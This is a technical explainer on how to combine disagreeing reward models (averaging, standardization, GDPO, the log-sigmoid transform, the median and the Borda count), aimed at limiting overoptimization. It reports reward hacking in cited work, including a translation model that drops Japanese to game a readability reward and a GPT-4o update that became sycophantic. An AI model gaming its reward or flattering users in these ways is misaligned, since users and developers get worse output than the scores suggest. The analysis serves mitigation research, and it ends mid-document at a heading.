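# Combining disagreeing reward models: averages, ranks, worst cases and the biases that survive

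## What reward models are, why they disagree, and what a combination rule does

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how good people would find the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models because training requires judging far more responses than people could read. The scores are sometimes wrong, and training that rewards high scores then favours responses whose scores are too high.

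A common precaution is to build several reward models, called an ensemble, and score every response with all of them. The models often disagree, so the developer needs a combination rule, a function that turns their scores or rankings into one score or one winner. The obvious rule is to average the scores. Other rules add up ranks, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty where the models disagree. These rules can pick different responses from the same scores, and they differ in which mistakes they let through.

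### Learning a score from pairwise choices

The usual training data are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer takes a pretrained language model, swaps its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjusts the parameters until the numbers predict the choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give the standard link between scores and choices, a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

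P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))].

The second form shows that only the gap between the two scores matters. Suppose a model scores one response 2 and another 1, a gap of 1. The formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If the annotator chooses it, the training loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice) is 0.31. If the annotator chooses the other one, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the total loss over the data set. For a pair on which 80% of annotators favour y₁, the loss is lowest when the gap equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

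Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. *RewardBench 2* makes the test harder by offering four responses per prompt, only one of them right in most test areas, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Accuracy only partly predicts how useful a reward model will be. Malik and colleagues found that training could produce a much worse language model when the reward model was built on a base model from a different family, regardless of its benchmark score.

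### Using the score, and overusing it

Best-of-n is the simpler use and leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses that the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when nothing has changed. The quantity to maximize is then

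average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model,

where the developer chooses β. In theory the best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start and whose scores differ by 1. With β at 1 their odds become about 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.1 they become about 22,000 to 1. This is why Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large once a policy (the language model under training) is optimized against it.

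Overoptimization, a form of reward hacking, means pushing a reward score so far that it keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers had often noticed it before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the penalty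 weight). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence; it acted like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the same design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 to that logarithm, so more labels raise the safe limit slowly. This makes it attractive to get more out of existing labels by training several models on them.

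### Equal accuracy, different scores

Two reward models can be about equally accurate on the same test and still disagree about a new response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) showed this in *Helping or Herding?* using T5, an openly available language model. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text the model reads. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed. The 25 medium-sized models for judging summaries of Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

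Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to underspecification. The comparisons determine how a reward model should score responses like those in the data, but not how it should score anything else. Many functions fit the comparisons equally well, and the seed affects which one training produces. Optimization then increases the disagreement, because it moves the language model's output towards responses unlike those in the data, where nothing makes the reward models agree.

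Reward models can disagree even when their training differs very little. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) attached ten scoring layers to one shared, frozen language model and trained them all on the same preference data. The ten layers still gave different scores to the same response, and they also differed in the gap between their scores for a good and a bad response.

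The base model has a more systematic effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Similarly, across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained language models. They then trained their own reward models from both base models, using identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again and was slow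 to fade.

The last source of disagreement is the training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. Reward models trained on two samples of labels will therefore differ somewhat, even when the same people labeled both. A reward model also reduces helpfulness, honesty and many other qualities to a single number, as the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out, and each data set implies its own weighting of those qualities.

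### No common zero and no common unit

Some of the disagreement between reward models has nothing to do with which response is better. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt changes none of its predictions. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. The constant can differ between prompts, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) have the same loss for every function C of the prompt x, and training does not favour one over the other.

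With a single reward model this freedom does no harm. Best-of-n picks the same response, and in the KL-penalized solution the constant multiplies every probability by the same factor and drops out. With several models it can decide the outcome. Let two models score two drafts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Second draft | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |

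The first draft has the higher mean and the second has the higher minimum. Adding 10 to both of model 2's scores changes neither how it ranks the drafts nor the gap between their scores. The means become 7.5 and 7.25, so the first draft still has the higher mean. But the minima become 4 and 2, so the first draft now has the higher minimum too. A penalty on disagreement is just as sensitive to this shift, because it counts the added 10 as disagreement between the models. Eisenstein and colleagues call minimum and median scores meaningless unless the arbitrary constant in each model's scores is removed. They remove it by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

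The unit of the scores is a separate problem. In practice it depends on how consistent the labels were and how long training ran, although in principle the formula fixes it, since a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. If every annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, no finite gap is best, and the loss keeps falling as training widens the gap. If a random quarter of those labels are flipped, the best gap for the pair is ln 3, about 1.1. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the original language model averaged zero, and they rescaled the proxies because the gold model's all-or-nothing labels had distorted the proxies' confidence. The unit affects the mean. If model 2's original scores are multiplied by 10, the means become 7 and 13.5 and the second draft wins, even though each model still ranks the drafts as it did before.

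Developers can put reward models on a common scale in several ways, each of which involves choices. *DARC* (2026), a method for picking responses when scorers disagree, subtracts the mean from each scorer's results for a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. This removes the constant for every prompt, but a response's adjusted score then depends on which other responses are in the pool. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) instead estimate one offset and one unit for each model from separate calibration data. They note that a global correction like this can leave offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

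### Models as voters, responses as candidates

Combining reward models can be described in the terms of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many preferences into one decision. Each reward model is a voter, and the combination rule is the voting system. The candidates are the responses that the models score together for one prompt, and they make up the candidate pool.

Combining reward models resembles voting closely but imperfectly. Voters in an election may simply want different things, whereas reward models are all meant to estimate one quantity, so it makes sense to ask whether a combination rule gets the right answer, though that quantity may not be well defined. In the survey by Halpern and colleagues, the voters are the human annotators. Training even a single reward model already merges their conflicting judgments into one score, so combining several models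 adds a second round of aggregation.

Write rᵢ(y) for the score that model i, one of k models, gives to response y. Four rules cover most of what developers and researchers use:

| Rule | Combined score of response y | Related name |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | m(y) = [r₁(y) + … + rₖ(y)] / k | mean optimization |
| Borda count | number of responses in the pool that score below y, added up over the k models | orders responses as mean rank does, if there are no ties |
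| Lowest score | the smallest of r₁(y), …, rₖ(y) | worst-case optimization |
| Variance penalty | m(y) − λ × average over i of [rᵢ(y) − m(y)]² | uncertainty-weighted optimization |

Coste and colleagues use related names for the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty, and leave the developer to set the weight λ. Unlike these rules, which use the scores themselves, the Borda count uses only each model's ranking of the responses, so offsets and units cannot affect it. Variants include the median and a penalty based on the standard deviation instead of the variance.

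Large developers face the same choice in a looser form when they train one system on reward signals from many sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the set of signals and their relative weights shape how a model behaves. The company's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The released model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

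### Opposing, individual and shared errors

How well a combination rule works depends on how the models' errors are related. Afrin and Shihab write each score as the sum of the response's true quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that varies from response to response. Once the offsets are removed, only the error can push a bad response to the top. This error can take several forms.

Reward models have opposing biases when the same feature raises some models' scores and lowers others'. Length is probably one such feature. Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models wrote summaries that were too long when the reward models had learned from ratings of summary quality, and too short when the reward models checked facts. An ensemble with both kinds of reward model would include some that favor longer summaries and some that favor shorter ones.

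A single model can also make an error that the others don't. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic reply that one member of an ensemble scored well, a mistake that the other members could offset.

A shared bias pushes every model's score in the same direction. The same researchers trained assistants for helpfulness on preference data in which about 8% of answers, preferred and rejected alike, were formatted as lists. The data therefore gave no evident reason to favour lists. After training, roughly half of the assistants' answers were lists when the training used any of three of the five reward models, or the ensemble of all five.

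### One example with all three errors

An invented case puts these errors side by side. Three reward models score responses to one prompt on a common scale, with no offsets between them. For an ordinary response each model computes

score = quality + (length coefficient × length) + list bonus.

Length is relative to a typical response, so +2 is long and −2 is short. The length coefficient is +1 for model 1, −1 for model 2 and 0 for model 3. All three add 4.5 for a list. The formula does not apply to response X, which is worthless but exploits a flaw that only model 1 has.

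| Response | Quality | Length | List? | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +2 | no | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | no | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | −2 | no | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | yes | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| X | 0 | 0 | no | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In a pool of A, B and C, the only errors are the opposite length biases of Models 1 and 2. Model 2 ranks the three responses in reverse. Model 1's bias is just as large, but it ranks them correctly because the better responses here happen to be longer. Which rules recover the true order from these nine scores, and would they still do so if the two length coefficients were not equal and opposite?

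Adding X to that pool tests whether one faulty model's score of 12 can make a response win when the other two models score it at zero, and what a rule gives up to prevent that. Adding D instead poses a harder problem. D is worse than both A and B, but every model scores it above both, and the three models agree on it perfectly. A rule that uses only the scores would need some basis for discounting that agreement.

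## Averaging scores

In the pool of A, B and C, the mean-score rule gives A a score of 3, the average of 5, 1 and 3. B gets 2 and C gets 0.5. These means equal the responses' true qualities, so the rule picks A, the best response. A's length raises model 1's score by 2 and lowers model 2's by 2, so the two errors cancel in the average.

A can win even when the length coefficients cancel only partly, as long as the remaining bias is small compared with the differences in quality. If model 2's coefficient is −c instead of −1, the average coefficient over the three models is (1 − c)/3, and A has the highest mean for any c from 0 up to 2.5. B wins between 2.5 and 3.25, and C, the worst response, wins above 3.25.

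In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two systems that fill in missing parts of images, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, using preferences taken from nine public reward models. One reward model, HPSv2, favoured bright, intricate and vividly coloured images, while another, PickScore, tended the opposite way. PickScore therefore worked better with BrushNet, whose images were already vivid, and HPSv2 worked better with the plainer FLUX.1 Fill. On one benchmark judged by GPT-4, BrushNet scored 82.7 with PickScore and 79.9 with HPSv2, while FLUX.1 Fill scored 84.2 and 84.7. A simple ensemble of the reward models scored 82.2 with BrushNet and 84.6 with FLUX.1 Fill, close to the better of the two each time. Yuan and colleagues still found reward hacking with this ensemble, but less of it after they calibrated the reward models against one another.

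### What the average assumes

With a unit added, the earlier breakdown of a score into quality, offset and error becomes

rᵢ(y) = uᵢ × quality(y) + cᵢ + eᵢ(y),

where uᵢ is the model's unit, cᵢ is its arbitrary constant for the prompt, and eᵢ(y) is its error on this response. The mean score is then

average unit × quality(y) + average constant + average error on y.

The average constant is the same for every response to the prompt, so the mean, unlike the lowest score, needs no common zero point.

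Averaging does need errors that average out to roughly zero, and response X breaks this assumption. Model 1's score of 12 raises X's mean to 4, above A's 3. A larger ensemble would reduce the effect of this error: with nine sound models beside the faulty one, X's mean would be only 1.2. But a single score can raise the mean without limit, and in an ensemble of ten, an error above 30 would be enough for X to beat A. Training that rewards high means also favours responses with ever larger errors, so adding models may only delay the problem.

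The mean also needs comparable units. Multiplying all of model 2's scores by 5 or 20 changes the totals as follows:

| Sum of the three scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 multiplied by 5 | 13 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Model 2 multiplied by 20 | 28 | 44 | 49 |

B overtakes A once the factor passes 4, and C leads once it passes 10. At a factor of 20, model 2's penalty for length is 20 times as large as model 1's bonus for it, and the sum mostly reproduces model 2's ranking.

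### How a large unit takes over training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has this problem when developers give it several rewards. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and converts each response's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and compute the advantage from the total.

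Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training barely responds to the first.

They also showed this effect by training a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward penalizes difficult Japanese words. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid these words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether. One of its outputs was an English paraphrase with a readability score of 0.99. On the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. When Ichihara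 and colleagues gave both rewards the same spread before adding them, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66.

### Standardizing each model's scores

The standard repair is the z-score, the conversion that *DARC* uses:

zᵢ(y) = [rᵢ(y) − mean of model i's scores in the pool] / standard deviation of those scores.

The rule then averages the z-scores. The averages for A, B and C are about 0.33, 0.16 and −0.49, so A wins. Multiplying model 2's scores by 20 doesn't change these averages, because the factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of each z-score. Ichihara and colleagues prove that adding a constant to any reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes the order.

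The original scores were already on a common scale, and standardizing them cuts A's lead over B from 1 to 0.17, although a unit of quality still adds about 0.98 to the average. A standard deviation measures how much a model's scores vary in the pool, whatever the cause. Model 2's scores vary little because its length bias works against quality in this pool. Dividing them by their small standard deviation gives model 2 more weight, and its bias then outweighs model 1's.

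Adding a response can also change which of the others wins, because z-scores depend on the whole pool. When X is added, its score of 12 from model 1 becomes a z-score of only 1.54, and X comes last. A still wins, with 0.37 to B's 0.23. But if model 1 gave X 40 instead of 12, the standard deviation of model 1's scores would rise from 5.0 to 16.7. That would shrink A's lead over B in model 1's z-scores, and B would narrowly win overall, even though X would still come last.

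The protection against X weakens as the pool grows. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* that one outlier among N responses can reach a z-score of √(N − 1), which is 2.65 for a pool of 8 and 15.97 for a pool of 256. Suppose X reaches this maximum with model 1 in the larger pool, while models 2 and 3 each place it two standard deviations below their averages. Its mean z-score is still about 4, so another response would need z-scores of around 6 from both of those models to beat it. Chen and colleagues instead convert each score's rank into a value on a normal curve, which limits an outlier to 1.53 in the pool of 8 and 2.89 in the pool of 256.

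### Separate normalization in group-based training

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, built this standardization into GRPO. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, first computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group, and then adds them with weights chosen by the developer:

Aⱼ(y) = [rⱼ(y) − group mean of rⱼ] / group standard deviation of rⱼ,

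A(y) = w₁A₁(y) + … + wₙAₙ(y).

It then standardizes A over the whole training batch so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had already used the same sum with equal weights, but without standardizing over the batch.

Liu and colleagues wanted to stop GRPO from discarding information. Suppose each group has two responses scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, one response passes both tests and the other passes neither, so the totals are 2 and 0. In another group, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO gives advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 in both groups, although the first shows a clearer difference. GDPO gives 1.41 and −1.41 in the first group and 0.71 and −0.71 in the second.

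In the GDPO paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A DeepSeek model of the same size, trained to solve competition mathematics within a length limit, got 29.4% of AIME problems right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The untrained model got 29.8% right but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers, compared with 6.5% after GDPO, so GDPO shortened the answers without improving accuracy. Other researchers have since adopted the method, including for search agents in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

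Separate normalization hides how strongly a reward distinguishes the responses. Scores of 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01 have the same z-scores as scores of −8, 2 and 12. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 means that people are almost evenly split, while a gap of 10 means they are almost certain to prefer the higher-scored response. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect multiplies each reward's weight by 1/σ, where σ is its standard deviation on that prompt. A reward model whose scores barely differ therefore gets a very large weight, and much of what it contributes may be noise. Pass-or-fail rewards largely avoid this problem because their standard deviation in a group of four is either zero or between 0.50 and 0.58, but reward models don't, because their scores are continuous. GDPO implementations usually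 add a small constant to the denominator, but this only matters when the scores are almost identical.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids the amplification by fixing each reward's mean and standard deviation before training, using a large sample of the starting model's answers. Nearly tied scores then stay nearly tied, and a response's converted score no longer depends on the other responses in its group. However, the fixed values may fit less well as training changes the model's answers.

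Standardizing doesn't correct for overlap between models. If two of three models make nearly the same judgments, those judgments enter the sum twice. Olaleye and colleagues try to fix this by whitening, which multiplies the list of standardized scores by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards. If two equally weighted models are almost identical and a third is independent of them, whitening changes the weights from 1, 1 and 1 to about 0.71, 0.71 and 1.

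With unequal weights, whitening can give a reward a negative weight. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, this happens to the second reward once their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, the correlation was about 0.98 and the weights became 2.94 and −2.01. Training then lowered the second reward, which was for correct formatting, from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool-calling experiments with three rewards, the method raised the training reward by 3.8% over GDPO but did not improve accuracy on new problems.

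Separate normalization makes most sense for reward models, whose units are largely arbitrary results of training, and is harder to justify where a developer has deliberately chosen the scales. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of raw rewards and changes only the number that GRPO divides it by. In the paper's worked example, one large-scale reward accounts for 91.1% of the variance that sets this divisor. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in that variance with correlations, so that every reward counts equally in the divisor. This affects how strongly a group of responses influences training but not their order, so C would still win in the rescaled example. In the paper's coding tests, which used seven rewards between 0 and 1 with weights set by hand, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved 51.5% of problems on average, against 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3%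 with GRPO.

Rewards on the same scale may still influence training unequally. Liu and colleagues found that their models first maximized whichever reward was easier to earn, which in this case was the reward for short answers. Cutting that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

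### The log-sigmoid transform

Z-scores change a model's unit but keep the relative sizes of the gaps between its scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead compress high scores. They choose a reference response for each prompt and replace each score by

uᵢ(y) = log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(reference)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

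Under the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(reference)) is the predicted probability that people prefer y to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments are independent given the prompt and response, the product is the probability that y is preferred to the reference in every judgment, so the sum works like a logical AND.

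Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each. Another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, about 4.4, because the very high score makes up for the poor one. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transform gives a higher score to the response that is good on both.

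The flattening at the top also limits the damage from a single inflated score. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3 to its raw score. In training with a KL penalty and β at 1, that increase multiplies the response's odds by 10, compared with about 1.01 for transformed scores. In the invented case, if all three models score the reference at 2, X's probabilities of beating it are almost 1, 0.12 and 0.12, and their product is 0.014. The products for A, B and C are 0.19, 0.125 and 0.003, so A wins. A would still win if model 1 raised X's score from 12 to 1,000.

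Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Summing the transformed scores improved the model more than summing the raw scores at every level of KL divergence, and models trained on the raw sum usually fell short on one of the two qualities.

The transform needs a sensible reference score. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the scores of stock refusals, and for helpfulness they estimated the score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. The transform is designed to discard most differences above the reference, including real ones. Below the reference it is close to a straight line, so one very low score can still pull a good response's average down. The average is therefore vulnerable mainly to reward models that score too low, rather than to those that score too high.

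It also assumes that each model's scores are correctly scaled in Bradley-Terry units. If model 2's scores are 20 times too large, it places A 20 points below the reference, and B wins. The independence assumption suits models that measure separate qualities better than models that all estimate the same quality. When three nearly identical models each put the chance at 80%, the product is 51%, well below each model's estimate.

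### The median score

The median takes the middle score instead of the average. The medians for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0.5, and the median for X is 0, so A wins even with X in the pool. X's median would stay at 0 whatever score Model 1 gave it. More generally, a minority of faulty models cannot raise the median above the highest score from a sound model.

The median works so well here partly because the score from the unbiased model 3 always lies between the other two. The median does not cancel opposing biases as the mean does. If the three length coefficients were +1, +1 and −2, they would still add up to zero, so the mean would still equal the true quality. The median would equal the score shared by the two +1 models, including their full bias towards length.

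A common zero point matters much more for the median than for the mean, because the median depends on which model's score is in the middle. If we subtract 10 from all of model 1's scores, the means all fall by 3.3 and A still wins, but the medians become 1, 2 and 0.5, and B wins. If we also add 10 to all of model 3's scores, model 2's score is always the middle one, so the median gives the same ranking as model 2 and C wins.

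Eisenstein and colleagues fixed each reward model's constant during training and found that the median did slightly worse than the mean. They used five of their largest reward models, pretrained separately, to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model scored the mean's pick above the starting model's output 90.0% of the time, and the median's pick 88.9% of the time. For the best of 32 assistant replies, the figures were 81.6% and 79.8%. The five models were trained the same way with different random seeds, so probably none was badly broken and the median's resistance to a broken model made little difference.

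### Averaging weights instead of scores

All these methods have to run every model on every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the reward models' parameters instead. They fine-tune M reward models from one pretrained language model, with different settings and data orders, and then use the single model whose parameters are

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

Averaging the parameters of several reward models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. This works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close enough together that averaging their parameters also gives a good model. In a summarization test, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging parameters is more robust to wrong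 labels than averaging scores. Each run memorizes wrong labels differently, and the averaged model mostly keeps what the runs have in common.

*Merge and Guide* (2025) later applied the same shortcut to models that steer a language model's output towards several goals. The merged model performed almost as well as a weighted combination of the separate models' predictions.

But the need for a common starting point rules out some of the most useful ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues' 90.0% came from models with different pretraining runs; models that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%. Networks trained separately can fit the same data with different parameters, so averaging those parameters may produce a useless model. *Exploring Test-time Scaling via Prediction Merging on Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) tested this with recommendation models trained from scratch. Averaging the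 predictions of more models improved the results, but averaging the parameters of 16 models could reduce performance to random guessing. A developer who wants to combine a Gemma-based reward model with a Llama-based one therefore still has to combine their outputs.

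## Averaging ranks and the Borda count

Every rule that adds scores needs a way to make the models' units comparable. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping only each model's ranking of the responses.

Let ρᵢ(y) be the position of response y in model i's ranking of a pool of N responses, where 1 is the best. The mean rank of y is the average of its positions over the k models, and the response with the lowest mean rank wins. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda put forward as a voting rule in the eighteenth century, gives y one point from each model for every response that the model ranks below it. Without ties, model i ranks N − ρᵢ(y) responses below y, so

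Borda count of y = [N − ρ₁(y)] + … + [N − ρₖ(y)]

= k × (N − mean rank of y).

Since k and N are the same for every response, a lower mean rank always means a higher Borda count. For the pool of A, B and C, the points are:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Borda count | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.67 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.33 |

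A wins. Multiplying model 2's scores by 20 made C the winner under the mean-score rule, but it doesn't change the result here because model 2's ranking stays the same. A also wins when X joins the pool, with 6 points to B's 5, C's 4 and X's 3. X gets the same points from model 1 whether its score is 12 or 1,000, because it ranks first either way.

The same limit applies to model 2's bias. A strong enough bias against length makes A lose under the mean-score rule, but under the Borda count A keeps its lead of 4 points to 3 however much stronger the bias gets, because model 2 can't rank A lower than last. The limit doesn't help against D, because all three models rank D first, which gives it all 9 possible points in a pool with A, B and C.

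### From points to percentiles

A response can get at most k(N − 1) points. Dividing its Borda count by this number gives its Borda share, which is the average fraction of the other responses that the models rank below it. If the pool is a large random sample of a language model's responses, the Borda share approaches the response's average percentile, which is the chance, averaged over the reward models, that it outscores another random response to the same prompt.

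Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use this quantity for one reward model at a time and call it the calibrated reward:

C(y) = P[r(y) > r(z)] + ½ P[r(y) = r(z)],

where z is a random response from the language model before training. No increasing transformation of the scores can change it. Let m be any strictly increasing function. Then m(r(y)) is greater than m(r(z)) exactly when r(y) is greater than r(z), and ties remain ties. Every comparison comes out as before, so C(y) is the same for m(r) as for r. The function m can also differ between models and between prompts. Moving a model's zero, changing its unit and applying the log-sigmoid transform are all increasing transformations, so none of them affects a mean rank, a Borda count or an average percentile.

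The ½ in the formula matters because some scorers, such as language-model judges that give marks out of ten, produce many ties. Suppose one model ranks Q first, P second and R third, while another ties P and R above Q. If a response earns points only for the responses ranked below it, P and Q both get 2. With half a point for each tie, P wins with 2.5. The half points also ensure that the Borda count orders responses the same way as mean rank, provided that tied responses are each assigned the average of the positions they occupy.

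If no scores tie, the percentiles of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. Raw scores don't have this property. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model. On most prompts, the scores differed clearly from the percentiles, by amounts that varied between prompts.

Percentiles also limit the influence of one faulty model, which can change a response's average percentile by at most 1/k in an ensemble of k models. X ranks first with model 1 and last with the other two, so its Borda share is one third in a pool of any size, whereas its largest possible z-score grows with the pool. A less obvious exploit can still succeed. For example, a response with percentiles of 1, 0.6 and 0.6 averages 0.73 and beats one with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, which averages 0.70.

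Developers have to estimate percentiles from samples. Balashankar and colleagues draw K responses from the starting model and count how many score lower than y. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2K)) of the true percentile for all responses at once. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.14 with K = 100, the number they used, and 0.48 with K = 8, so a small sample gives only a rough estimate of a response's percentile.

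Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, reduce the need for large samples with a system that generates a small batch of responses and then decides whether a second batch is worth the extra compute and delay. The system estimates the percentile of the best response so far using a regression fitted on other prompts. Because percentiles always run from 0 to 1, the same penalty weights work for every task, which would not be true with raw scores.

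### The size of a gap

A ranking records which response scored higher, but not by how much. Suppose two models score P above Q by 0.01, which is close to a tie, and a third scores Q above P by 10, which is close to certainty. The mean-score rule picks Q, but P wins the Borda count by 2 points to 1. The Borda count prevents a mistake if the third model has malfunctioned, as model 1 does with X, but it causes one if P contains dangerous advice that only the third model detects.

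The loss of gap sizes also affects how opposing biases cancel. With only models 1 and 2, averaging the scores cancels the length biases, and the means for A, B and C are still their true qualities of 3, 2 and 0.5. But the two models' rankings are exact opposites, so each response gets 2 Borda points, and the information about quality is lost along with the biases. With all three models, A wins the Borda count only because the unbiased model 3 breaks this tie.

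A larger ensemble can recover some of the lost information. A is better by 1 and longer by 2, so a model ranks A above B whenever its length coefficient is greater than −0.5. If the coefficients in a large ensemble are spread evenly between −1 and 1, three quarters of the models rank A above B. The Borda count can benefit from opposing biases, but only if some models have a bias too weak to reverse the order.

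### How other responses affect the result

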